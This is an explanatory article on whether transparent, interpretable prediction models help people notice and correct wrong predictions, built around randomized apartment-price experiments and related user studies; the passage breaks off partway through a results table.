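# Do transparent models help people spot wrong predictions?

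## What transparent models are expected to do for their users

A transparent model is a predictive model whose users can see how it works. It is usually small enough to read, such as a checklist with points, a few if-then rules, or a formula with its numbers shown. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, the field that builds these models, recommend them for decisions about bail, medical treatment and credit. One reason they give is that a person who can see how a model made a prediction should be able to tell when it is wrong. This is partly a claim about people, and there was little evidence for it when Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) published *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four randomized experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 participants. In three of the four, people who saw a transparent model corrected its large mistakes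 less than people who did not.

### A model small enough to read

Doctors who monitor brain-injured patients with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, want to know which patients are likely to have a seizure. In 2016 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, her student Berk Ustun and a group of neurologists began work on a score that answers by addition. The score, 2HELPS2B, has six items. One of them, a type of brief rhythmic discharge on the recording, adds two points. The other five add one point each: an earlier seizure is one, and the rest are further patterns in the recording. As a formula,

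score = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆

where each x is 1 if the doctor finds the item and 0 if not. A table then converts the score into a risk: under 5 percent at zero points, 12 percent at one, 27 percent at two, 50 percent at three, and 95 percent at six or more. Behind the table is the curve 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)), so that each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. Hospitals now use the score, according to Duke Today's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025).

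2HELPS2B is built on a linear model, which multiplies each feature (a piece of information about the case) by a fixed number, called its coefficient, and adds up the results. The coefficient is how much the total changes when the feature increases by one unit. A model with few features is sparse. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a sparse linear model with whole-number coefficients a "scoring system" and notes that physicians have devised hundreds of them.

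If the hospital hides the points, a doctor ticks the six items in a program and reads "50 percent" off the screen. The arithmetic is the same, but the score is now a black box to her, because she knows only its inputs and its prediction. Rudin uses the term both for functions too complicated for anyone to follow, such as deep neural networks, and for functions that a company keeps secret, which may be simple. In the apartment experiments, the transparent and black-box versions made identical predictions and differed only in what they displayed.

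### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues against the common practice of using a black box for a high-stakes decision and building a second model to explain it. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be the black box itself, she says, so any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. She recommends using a transparent model from the start.

Rudin thinks it is mostly a myth that readable models predict less well, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offenses did about as well. She expects such results because many different models usually perform almost equally well on a limited set of data,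 and among so many there is likely to be a simple one. She also considers a legal mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would forbid deploying a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well.

Transparent models are expected, among other things, to let users check how a score was calculated. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, complain that nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS can recompute an individual's score, whereas a judge could memorize some of the simple alternatives and work them out without a calculator. They describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after a wrong entry on his COMPAS form. He spotted the error afterwards but could not show that it had changed his score, because he did not have the formula.

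A model with fewer inputs also gives people fewer chances to enter data incorrectly. Rudin supposes that people mistype one entry in a hundred and concludes that more than half of all COMPAS forms would then contain an error. If errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 6 percent of forms with six entries.

A transparent model also lets users see what a score leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. If the formula were open, judges could see the omission. They would also have some basis for deciding how far to adjust the estimate, which is very hard when they do not know how much weight the other factors carry.

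Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and may well create distrust. On this view, transparency should make users more selective, so that they rely on a model only where it deserves their trust.

Most of this concerns what a user could do with a readable model, not whether users do it. The 2021 survey explicitly leaves out problems of human-computer interaction. Rudin, Wang and Coker report a case from California in which a data-entry error got through even though the scoring system was an easy sum of a handful of inputs. Someone entered a defendant's criminal history as much lighter than it was, and the man went free before his trial and murdered a bystander.

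### Predicting, following, overriding

"Understandable" can refer to at least three abilities of a model's user: predicting the model's output before seeing it, following the model when its prediction is good, and replacing a bad prediction with a better estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured these separately. For the third, people only had to notice an inaccurate prediction and give a more accurate one; they did not have to know why the model was wrong.

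A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others. For example, three doctors might each use the seizure score on the same ten patients, when its risk estimate is sound for nine of them and far too low for the tenth.

- Dr. Adler has the points in front of her. She works out all ten risks in advance, correctly, and accepts all ten. She predicts the model perfectly and follows it perfectly, and she misses its one mistake.
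- Dr. Brandt sees only percentages and could not have guessed them. He accepts nine, but balks at the tenth, because the patient looks much worse than a 12 percent risk would suggest.
- Dr. Costa knows the points by heart and thinks they are too low across the board, so she raises every estimate. She improves the tenth and spoils the other nine.

Dr. Brandt is the only one of the three who uses the score well, even though he understands it least. This example is contrived to show that testing whether people can predict a model cannot replace testing whether they catch its errors.

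Seeing the formula could also make people override the model more often or less often. Someone who understands a model may be better able to see where it fails, but may also feel more comfortable with it and accept its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered both possibilities, so when they registered their hypotheses before the first experiment, they predicted a difference without specifying its direction. They suspected that transparency would help.

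### The broken leg

The standard example of a justified override comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a trained person or a statistical rule makes better forecasts about people from the same information. He imagined a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. The statistical table still gives 90 percent, but anyone who knows about the leg will rightly put the chance near zero. In a broken-leg case, the person knows something decisive that the model does not use. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl returned to the example in *Science* in 1989, with a fractured femur and a formula for weekly movie attendance.

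Broken-leg cases do exist, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones.

This fits a long record of comparisons, which Recht (2025) reviews in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. One of the earliest used a model as transparent as any. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board on 21 factors, each worth 0 or 1, and added up the results. He compared his sums with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men:

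| Forecaster | Correct when forecasting no violation | Correct when forecasting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's sum | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method gave a forecast for every man.

Later reviews found similar results. In 2000, Grove and colleagues gathered 136 comparisons. The mechanical method was more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, the two were roughly level in 48 percent, and clinicians were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6 percent. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues counted 48 comparisons, of which 52 percent favored the statistical method and 10 percent favored the clinician.

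Recht argues that the rules of the contest nearly determine the result. Meehl's problems have a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed set of data, and forecasts are scored by their average over many cases. Under those rules, the best forecast for everyone with the same data depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, and statistical methods are good at counting.

The seizure score shows how accurate a doctor's overrides must be to improve on a model's predictions. Of 100 patients with one point each, 12 will have a seizure. A doctor who must answer yes or no for each patient, and has no other information, does best by always answering no, which is right for 88 of them. To do better, she has to switch some answers to yes. Each switch gains a correct answer if the patient has a seizure and loses one if not, so more than half of her switches must be right, in a group where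 only about one patient in eight has a seizure. Evidence as strong as a broken leg easily meets that standard, but most hunches don't.

This makes the expectation about transparent models harder to meet, because the display has to help people recognize which predictions to override. A display that only led them to override more often would probably make their estimates worse on average.

### Where a wrong prediction comes from

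Which cases those are depends on what has gone wrong, and a visible formula is not equally useful for every kind of fault.

Sometimes an input is wrong, as when a nurse ticks "earlier seizure" for a patient who never had one and the score comes out a point too high. Someone has to compare the form with the patient's history to catch the mistake. The coefficients don't reveal it, but they do show how much it changes the score, which is information Rodríguez lacked.

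In other cases, every input is correct but the model leaves out something important. The broken leg is one example. Another is the COMPAS score of a man in Broward County who faced a kidnapping charge. He had no earlier crimes and received the lowest possible risk score. A list of the model's features may be enough to alert the user to such an omission. The coefficients help mainly afterwards, when the user decides how much to correct the prediction.

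The remaining kind of error comes from the formula itself. A simple linear model adds the same amount for a feature whatever the other features are. Suppose, for illustration, that an earlier seizure means little in patients whose recordings are otherwise clean. The seizure score would still add its full point for them, and the risk would come out too high even if every item were ticked correctly. To catch this error, the user has to notice that the combination of features is unusual and realize that adding the points will give the wrong risk.

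The apartment experiments test that last kind of fault. One test case was an apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model priced far too high. The model used both the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and both figures were correct. Some participants also had some information their model lacked, because they saw eight facts about each apartment while their model used only two. But every participant could see the unusual combination of bathrooms and floor area, whether or not they were shown the model's coefficients.

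## How the apartment-price experiments worked

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked participants to estimate what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. Participants all saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and, with a single exception, the same prediction from a model, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The researchers held the predictions fixed so that they could test the effect of seeing a model's coefficients. A transparent model and a black box would usually make different predictions, so one group might have done better simply because its model was more accurate.

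### Four presentations of nearly the same model

The eight features were the number of bedrooms, the number of bathrooms, the floor area in square feet, the total number of rooms, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. On the screen, arrows ran from the features that the model used into a box labeled "model". The researchers assigned people at random to one of four main conditions, whose names use "clear" for transparent and "BB" for black box:

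- **CLEAR-2:** the model uses bathrooms and floor area, and the screen shows their coefficients.
- **CLEAR-8:** the model uses all eight features, and the screen shows all the coefficients.
- **BB-2:** the model uses bathrooms and floor area, without visible coefficients.
- **BB-8:** the model uses all eight features, without visible coefficients.

People in the black-box conditions did not know that the model was a simple sum and could not rule out a deep neural network.

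The team built the models by fitting linear regressions to apartment sales from 2013 to 2015, taken from the real-estate website StreetEasy. Linear regression chooses the coefficients that bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual prices overall. The first model used the two most predictive features, and the team rounded its coefficients to make them easy to read. For the eight-feature model, they kept those two coefficients and the constant and fitted only the other six. Both models explain 82 percent of the variance in prices, which means their squared errors are on average 18 percent as large as they would be if the mean price were predicted for every apartment.

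The six extra features change the predictions little. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues published the predictions for each apartment, and the coefficients can be worked out from these. The model adds $90,000 per bedroom, for example, and subtracts $25,000 per room. For every apartment in the experiments, the six adjustments add up to less than $100,000. The team picked ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction.

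By design, this control excludes the trade-off between accuracy and transparency. In some fields, such as image recognition, complex models predict better than simple ones, and a user might gain more from the extra accuracy than she loses by not seeing the formula.

### Two apartments with too many bathrooms

The two-feature model is

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

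The researchers used this formula's coefficients to look for apartments that it would price badly. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the apartment, so it should price a small apartment with several bathrooms far too high. They used two such apartments, numbered 11 and 12. The table compares them with an ordinary apartment that participants saw during training.

| | Ordinary apartment | Apartment 11 | Apartment 12 |
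|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bathrooms | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Square feet | 750 | 750 | 726 |
| For bathrooms | $350,000 | $700,000 | $1,050,000 |
| For floor area | $750,000 | $750,000 | $726,000 |
| Constant | −$260,000 | −$260,000 | −$260,000 |
| **Prediction** | **$840,000** | **$1,190,000** | **$1,516,000** |
| Sale price | $849,000 | $649,000 | none (invented) |

Apartment 11 has the same floor area, bedrooms and rooms as the ordinary apartment, plus one more bathroom. The formula's price for it is $350,000 higher, but it sold for $200,000 less. The extra bathroom may not have caused the lower price, since apartment 11 also spent 225 days on the market, compared with 51 for the ordinary one. Still, buyers clearly did not pay close to $350,000 for the bathroom.

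The coefficient is probably so large because a second bathroom usually comes with other things that buyers want. Of the 20 ordinary apartments in the first experiment, five had two bathrooms, and all five had at least two bedrooms and at least 1,140 square feet. In a one-bedroom apartment, a second bathroom mostly takes space from the other rooms. In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues attribute the mistake to the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, which neither model includes. The eight-feature model includes the number of bedrooms, but only as a separate term in the sum.

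The researchers invented Apartment 12 because their data contained no real apartment with an odd layout that both models overpriced by the same large amount. Both models' predictions for it round to $1.5 million. The two-feature model would price it at $816,000 if it had one bathroom instead of three. The researchers are confident that $1.5 million is too high, and they are probably right, but without a sale price nobody can say by how much.

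The two models' predictions differ only for apartment 11, where the two-feature model's prediction rounds to $1.2 million and the eight-feature model's to $1.1 million. The researchers therefore couldn't compare how far people in the two-feature and eight-feature conditions moved away from the model's prediction. Because the apartment has a sale price, they could still compare how accurate people's estimates were. For apartment 12, they could compare how far people moved away from the prediction, but not how accurate their estimates were.

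### A session in Experiment 1

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They lived in the United States and had approval ratings above 97 percent from earlier tasks. Each received $2.50, regardless of how accurate their estimates were.

Each session began with instructions. In the transparent conditions, these included a plain-English explanation of the model's formula. The model multiplied the number of bathrooms by $350,000 and the floor area by a set dollar amount, then subtracted an "adjustment factor" of $260,000. Before continuing, all participants had to correctly answer how many features their model used.

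Participants then went through ten training apartments in random order. For each one, they saw the features and the model's prediction, estimated the price, and then saw the actual sale price. The researchers chose the apartments so that training gave people a fair idea of how good the model was on ordinary apartments. They worked out the spread of errors to expect in a typical set of ten, from about $500,000 too low to $300,000 too high. For each size of error, they drew two apartments, one for the training set and one for the test set. None of the training apartments had an odd layout, so participants never saw the model fail on one during training.

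The test consisted of twelve new apartments, each in three steps:

1. The participant saw the apartment and the model and guessed what the model would predict, using a slider from zero to $3 million.
2. The model's actual prediction appeared below the guess, and the participant rated how likely it was to be right.
3. With both numbers still on the screen, the participant estimated the price that the apartment had sold for.

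Participants also rated their confidence in their guess and in their final estimate. They did not see any true prices during the test. As a baseline, a fifth group of 252 people only estimated the prices, without a model.

The first ten test apartments were ordinary and came in random order. The two unusual ones, apartments 11 and 12, always came last, because Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had found in 2015 that people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake. An absurd price for a three-bathroom apartment early on could have changed how people treated the model on the ordinary apartments. The fixed order also meant that everyone saw the unusual apartments after 20 reasonable-looking predictions, which may have made people less watchful, though the experiment cannot show whether it did.

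### What the researchers measured

Suppose that a participant, Maya, is looking at one of the ordinary test apartments, with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet. She guesses that the model will predict $1.3 million. It predicts $1.6 million. Her own estimate is $1.5 million, and the apartment in fact sold for $1.75 million. Three of the measures follow directly:

- **Simulation error** is |m − u_m|, where m is the model's prediction and u_m is her guess of it. Hers is |1.6 − 1.3| million, or $300,000.
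- **Deviation** is |m − u_a|, where u_a is her own estimate of the price. Hers is |1.6 − 1.5| million, or $100,000.
- **Prediction error** is |a − u_a|, where a is the actual price. Hers is |1.75 − 1.5| million, or $250,000. Had she accepted the model's figure, she would have been off by only $150,000.

The fourth measure needs an estimate from before she saw the model's prediction. Suppose she had started at $1.2 million.

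- **Weight of advice** is |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is her first estimate and u₂ is her final one. Hers is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way to the model's prediction.

Weight of advice can differ between people who have the same deviation. Someone who estimated $1.5 million from the start and stayed there has the same $100,000 deviation as Maya but a weight of advice of zero. Weight of advice is undefined when the first estimate equals the model's prediction, so the researchers left those cases out. Because the formula uses absolute values, a person who moves away from the prediction gets the same score as one who moves an equal distance toward it.

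A small deviation on ordinary apartments counts as following good advice, while a large one on apartments 11 and 12 counts as noticing and correcting a mistake. If Maya puts apartment 12 at $1.1 million, her deviation is $400,000 and she has done well. If she puts it at $1.9 million, her deviation is also $400,000, but she has made the mistake worse. In the fourth experiment, the team therefore used the signed difference u_a − m, which is negative when a person's estimate is lower than the model's.

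"Good advice" here means good on average. On the ten ordinary test apartments, the two-feature formula missed the sale price by about $178,000 on average. Its worst miss was a three-bedroom apartment that it priced $560,000 too low, slightly more than its error on apartment 11. That was 22 percent of the three-bedroom apartment's price, while the error on apartment 11 was 83 percent of its price. The three-bedroom apartment also had no odd combination of features that could have warned anyone. Someone who wanted to do well on the ordinary apartments had little reason to depart from the model, even though it was sometimes badly wrong.

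### From one experiment to the next

Nobody took part in more than one of the four experiments.

| Experiment | Purpose | Conditions | Participants | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure the effects of transparency and number of features | CLEAR-2, CLEAR-8, BB-2, BB-8, no model | 1,250 | Original design |
| 2 | Check whether New York's high prices explained the results | Same five | 750 | Prices and maintenance fees divided by ten |
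| 3 | Measure following by weight of advice, and compare a model with a "human expert" | Four main conditions, plus BB-8 with the label "Human Expert" | 1,000 | First estimates before the model appeared; no guessing of its predictions |
| 4 | Test an explanation for why people missed the model's mistakes | Two-feature model, transparent or black box, with or without an outlier message | 800 | No guessing; fewer ordinary apartments; a new unusual one |

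Experiment 2 closely repeated the first experiment but cut prices to a tenth of the original, near the US median. Someone in Ohio might accept a prediction of $1.5 million for a one-bedroom apartment in Manhattan because they don't know what apartments there cost. At the lower prices, the model predicted $150,000 for apartment 12, which more participants could judge from experience.

Experiment 3 changed much more. It required first estimates that the model had not influenced. In a small trial run, participants estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those in CLEAR-2 soon began to give first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had picked up the coefficients from earlier apartments. In the full experiment, participants therefore estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model. They then went through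 the apartments again, seeing their first estimate and the model's prediction for each one before giving a final answer.

The training in Experiment 3 was also shorter. Participants estimated three prices and saw the true ones before the model was introduced, whereas people in Experiment 1 had compared ten of the model's predictions with actual sale prices. Experiment 3 was the only one in which transparency did not make people worse at correcting the large mistakes, but so much changed at once that there is no way to tell from its design which changes mattered.

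Experiment 4 used the design of Experiment 1 but dropped the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. Participants saw five training apartments and eight test apartments. Two of the test apartments were unusual: apartment 12 from earlier and a new made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula prices at $1.14 million. These two appeared in random order with an ordinary apartment between them. Half of the participants saw an outlier message, an on-screen warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As sessions got shorter, pay fell to $1.50 in Experiment 3 and $1.00 in Experiment 4.

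### Planned comparisons

Before each experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses by filing a public, dated document that set out what they expected. Twelve apartments, several conditions and several measures allow dozens of comparisons, and a few are likely to look impressive by chance. Readers can give more weight to the comparisons the team chose in advance. For Experiment 2, the team predicted that transparency would make people worse at correcting large mistakes, and more so for apartment 12 than for apartment 11. For Experiment 1, it had not predicted whether transparency would help or hurt, so finding that transparency helped would have contradicted the team's hypothesis only in Experiment 2. The team also published its data and code, which lets others run comparisons it did not plan.

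To find out whether people follow good advice more closely, the team planned a comparison between CLEAR-2 and BB-8, usually considered the most and least interpretable of the four models. These two differ in both transparency and number of features, so a gap between them could come from either, and the two effects could also cancel out.

A main effect of transparency compares the average of both transparent conditions with the average of both black-box conditions. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose the average deviations were as follows (these numbers are invented):

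| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Black box | $160,000 | $120,000 |

The contrast between CLEAR-2 and BB-8 is zero, but the main effect of transparency is $20,000, because deviations average $120,000 in the transparent conditions and $140,000 in the black-box ones. A finding of no difference between CLEAR-2 and BB-8 is therefore narrower than a finding that transparency makes no difference. The contrast also includes fewer people. In Experiment 1, it compares 504 participants, while the main effect uses all 998 who had a model. For the mistake on apartment 12, the team reports the main effect.

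Each participant estimated many prices, and someone who guesses high on one apartment tends to guess high on the next. Treating ten answers from one person as if they came from ten people would make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers therefore used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that accounts for each participant's tendency to guess high or low.

The researchers sized Experiment 1 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of $50,000 in deviation between CLEAR-2 and BB-8, so it was less likely to detect a smaller one. If it finds no significant difference between the two, a large effect is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

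### Limits of the design

The participants were laypeople who were paid a flat amount, so they had nothing to lose by being wrong. Random assignment makes the comparison between conditions fair for them, but it does not show whether experts, or people with money at stake, would respond to coefficients in the same way. An estate agent who has seen hundreds of apartments might recognize the three-bathroom layout at once, with or without coefficients. A bank that lends against an apartment has more reason to check the prediction carefully.

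All four experiments used one kind of model in one domain, and some details of that model may have affected the results. A formula that ignores bedrooms could strike people as too crude, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues suggest that participants might have judged it differently had they known that six more features would not improve it. The eight-feature formula subtracts money for each additional room, which can look like an error but makes statistical sense because the formula already includes bedrooms and bathrooms. It also adds $100,000 for each mile between the apartment and the subway, a coefficient calculated in the same way as the others. Anyone in CLEAR-8 who read that coefficient had some reason to doubt the model, which people in BB-8 lacked because they could not see the formula.

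The researchers collected estimates and confidence ratings but did not interview participants or record what they looked at, so there is no direct evidence of how people reached their estimates. Someone who lowers the price of apartment 12 may have noticed the number of bathrooms, or may just think $1.5 million is a lot for one bedroom.

The four experiments tested a narrow range of mistakes. Together they used only three unusual apartments, two of them invented, and the model overpriced all three for the same reason. They included no unusual apartment that the model underpriced and no mistake caused by a wrong input. Because every large mistake was an overestimate, a presentation that only made people lower their estimates for small apartments would seem to help them catch errors. Adding a few unusual apartments that the model underpriced would have shown whether people were catching errors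 or just guessing lower.

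## Predicting what the model will say

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions much more accurately than the other participants did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had expected this, and both experiments that asked for such guesses confirmed it. The table gives the average simulation error, the gap between the model's prediction and a participant's guess of it, on the ten ordinary test apartments.

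| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 (prices divided by ten) |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR-2 | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| BB-2 | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| BB-8 | $239,000 | $22,000 |
| CLEAR-8 | $261,000 | $26,000 |

The best guesses and the worst guesses both came from people who could see the coefficients.

### Two coefficients helped and eight did not

In Experiment 1, showing the coefficients cut the average error by $74,000 for the two-feature model but raised it by $22,000 for the eight-feature model. The effect of showing coefficients therefore depended on the number of features, which statisticians call an interaction. The two effects differ by $96,000, far too much to attribute to chance. The test statistic for the interaction was F = 41.48 in Experiment 1 and 43.14 in Experiment 2, whereas chance alone would usually give a value near 1.

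Visible coefficients reduced the error by $26,000 on average across the two models, but this main effect of transparency is misleading because neither model showed a similar effect on its own.

Showing people eight coefficients probably made them slightly worse at predicting the model. The researchers did not test CLEAR-8 against BB-8 alone. After seeing the data, they compared CLEAR-8 with the other three conditions together and found it significantly worse in both experiments, but those three include CLEAR-2, which makes the comparison lopsided. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the gap between CLEAR-8 and BB-8 at about two standard errors in Experiment 1 and about three in Experiment 2. A standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in such a gap.

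The two black-box groups also differed, by $33,000 in Experiment 1 and by $2,000 at the lower prices of Experiment 2. Neither group saw a coefficient, but knowing that the model used only bathrooms and floor area may have helped people in BB-2 a little, because they could ignore the other six facts.

For comparison, a participant who answered $1.25 million every time, the best single answer for these ten apartments, would have missed the model's rounded predictions by $390,000 on average. All four groups did much better, so even people with a black box had learned something about the model from the training apartments. A participant who had noticed only that the model predicts around $1,000 per square foot would have missed by $188,000 on average. That is slightly better than the average person in BB-2 and a good deal better than the average person in CLEAR-8, who had the whole formula on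 the screen.

At the other extreme, someone who worked out the two-feature formula exactly, without rounding the result, would have missed the model's prediction by about $27,000. The average error in CLEAR-2 was nearly five times that. Either most participants estimated loosely, or some calculated and others guessed.

### The arithmetic on the screen

Maya's apartment from the earlier example has two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet. It also has 4.5 rooms and an $863 maintenance fee, spent 93 days on the market, and is 0.122 miles from the subway and 0.278 miles from a school. The table shows the eight-feature formula applied to this apartment, with coefficients inferred from the published predictions.

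| Item | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 2 × $350,000 | $700,000 |
| Floor area | 1,140 × $1,000 | $1,840,000 |
| Constant | −$260,000 | $1,580,000 |
| Bedrooms | 2 × $90,000 | $1,760,000 |
| Total rooms | 4.5 × −$25,000 | $1,647,500 |
| Days on the market | 93 × −$200 | $1,628,900 |
| Maintenance fee | 863 × −$110 | $1,533,970 |
| Distance to subway | 0.122 × $100,000 | $1,546,170 |
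| Distance to school | 0.278 × $100,000 | $1,573,970 |

A person in CLEAR-2 is finished after the third row, with two easy multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. A person in CLEAR-8 has six more multiplications to do, some of them awkward, such as 863 times 110. Over twelve test apartments, that makes 96 multiplications in CLEAR-8 and 24 in CLEAR-2.

In this case, someone in CLEAR-8 could have ignored six of the eight coefficients and changed the result by only $6,030. Both totals round to $1.6 million. But she could not have known this in advance, because the individual terms are not small. The bedrooms add $180,000, and the subtractions for rooms and the maintenance fee cancel all of it.

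Doing more of the calculation without finishing it can therefore leave her with a worse guess. If she stops after the bedrooms, her total is $1.76 million, which is $160,000 above the model's rounded prediction, whereas stopping one row earlier would have left her $20,000 below it. This may be why showing the coefficients made guesses worse in CLEAR-8, though nobody recorded how participants reached them.

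### Learning the formula without being asked

People also seem to pick up a short formula when nobody asks them to predict the model. In the pilot for Experiment 3, roughly 240 participants estimated each price just before seeing the model and its prediction. Their first estimates were closer to the model's prediction in CLEAR-2 than in the other three conditions (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001).

The difference probably arose because only people in CLEAR-2 saw a formula short enough to remember. Participants could not have copied the model's prediction for an apartment, because they gave their estimates before seeing it. Random assignment makes it unlikely that people in CLEAR-2 started out with ideas about prices that resembled the model's. People in all four conditions had seen the same predictions for earlier apartments, so a general feel for the model's price level cannot explain the difference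 either.

The pilot does not show whether participants had learned the coefficients themselves, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues suspect. They may have learned something vaguer, such as that an extra bathroom adds a lot to the price, which would also have moved their estimates toward the model's. Either way, their sense of what makes an apartment expensive had come partly from the model.

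The researchers point out that this is often useful, since the model is usually more accurate than the person. But it makes it less useful for a user to form her own estimate first and then compare it with the model's. She can catch a mistake this way only if her estimate doesn't come from the model. If she has been using the model's coefficients in her head, the two numbers will agree even where the formula is badly wrong.

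### What makes a model easy to predict

The apartment experiments compared a short sum with a long one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage and colleagues, 2019) instead studied decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The study varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule's output, how often the same condition appeared, and the number of "cognitive chunks", which are new concepts that stand for a combination of old ones. For example, in a 2018 forerunner of that study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy", and later rules can refer to "windy".

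A chunk makes the rules shorter but gives the reader one more idea to keep track of. Lage and colleagues expected larger rule sets to slow people down, and they expected people to answer faster when a rule set named its chunks than when it spelled out the same combinations each time. According to the summary by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, both the size of the model and the number of chunks affected how well people could simulate it. Length therefore matters for rules as well as for sums.

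In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people predict an AI system's output by asking 24 students to think aloud as they did it. The system was a small neural network that sorted wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible. The students saw a simpler model that approximated the network, either a linear formula ("weights") or a decision tree ("rules"), which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

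Students followed the branches of the tree. When they used the formula, some did the sum roughly and concentrated on the largest terms. One student dismissed the small terms as "just fractions of the values". The same shortcut would have worked well for people in CLEAR-8. Other students didn't multiply at all. They remembered which features pushed the answer up or down, looked at whether each value was high or low, and judged the result from that.

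Rawshan and colleagues then ran an online study in which 340 people each predicted the network's answer for 40 cases and learned the right answer after each one. On some trials participants could see the tree or formula, and on others they had to rely on memory. When people with the tree had to rely on memory, their accuracy fell from 78.7 to 63.9 percent for mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 percent for wine. People with the formula did about as well either way. This fits the pilot, where people seemed to remember a short formula from one apartment to the next.

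Neither format was consistently better. When people worked from memory, the formula beat the tree on wine, 72.3 percent to 63.9. When they could see the display, the tree beat the formula on mushrooms, 78.7 percent to 65.6. The researchers suggest this is partly because the mushroom data are less linear.

Using six coefficients in the formula instead of three, or three levels in the tree instead of two, made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with the apartment experiments. But participants here only had to choose between two answers, which only requires knowing whether the sum is above or below zero, and a rough estimate is often enough for that. In the apartment experiments, people had to name a dollar amount, so every term they left out or got wrong could add to the error. The increase in length was also larger there, from two features to eight. Long formulas probably hurt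 most when the user needs a number.

Models can also be hard to read when the effect of one feature depends on another. A model that let the value of a bathroom depend on the number of bedrooms might price odd layouts better than the apartment formula does, but it would be harder to display. A common solution is to draw a heat map for each such pair of features. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead proposes drawing several curves for one feature, each for a different situation. In a model of bike rentals, for instance, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off.

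In the accompanying user study, 25 people answered two questions about how the predicted number of rentals changes with the hour. They got 54 percent right with the curves and 34 percent with the heat maps. Most of the difference came from the question that asked how long it takes for the change in hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, which 40 percent got right with the curves and 12 percent with the heat maps. On the other question, the figures were 68 and 56 percent. The 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert did not find the heat maps any easier than the rest did.

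The comparison favors the curves because everyone used them first and had a warm-up with them on an artificial example, but had no warm-up with the heat maps. The size of the advantage is uncertain, given the fixed order and the small number of people. The questions were also about the effect of a single feature, so the study does not show whether people could predict the model's complete output.

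All of this assumes that the display is accurate. A transparent model's coefficients always are, because they are the model, but an explanation of a black box may not be. This is the basis of Rudin's case against such explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how inaccurate explanations affect people's ability to predict an AI's answers. They showed 200 people a series of jagged curves and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the curve held a peak or a dip, and colored highlighting was meant to show where to look. The researchers generated the curves and answers themselves, without a real AI, so they could control exactly how much of the highlighting fell in the right place.

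Each participant had 20 practice curves with feedback and then 20 test curves without it. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Share of highlighting in the right place | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
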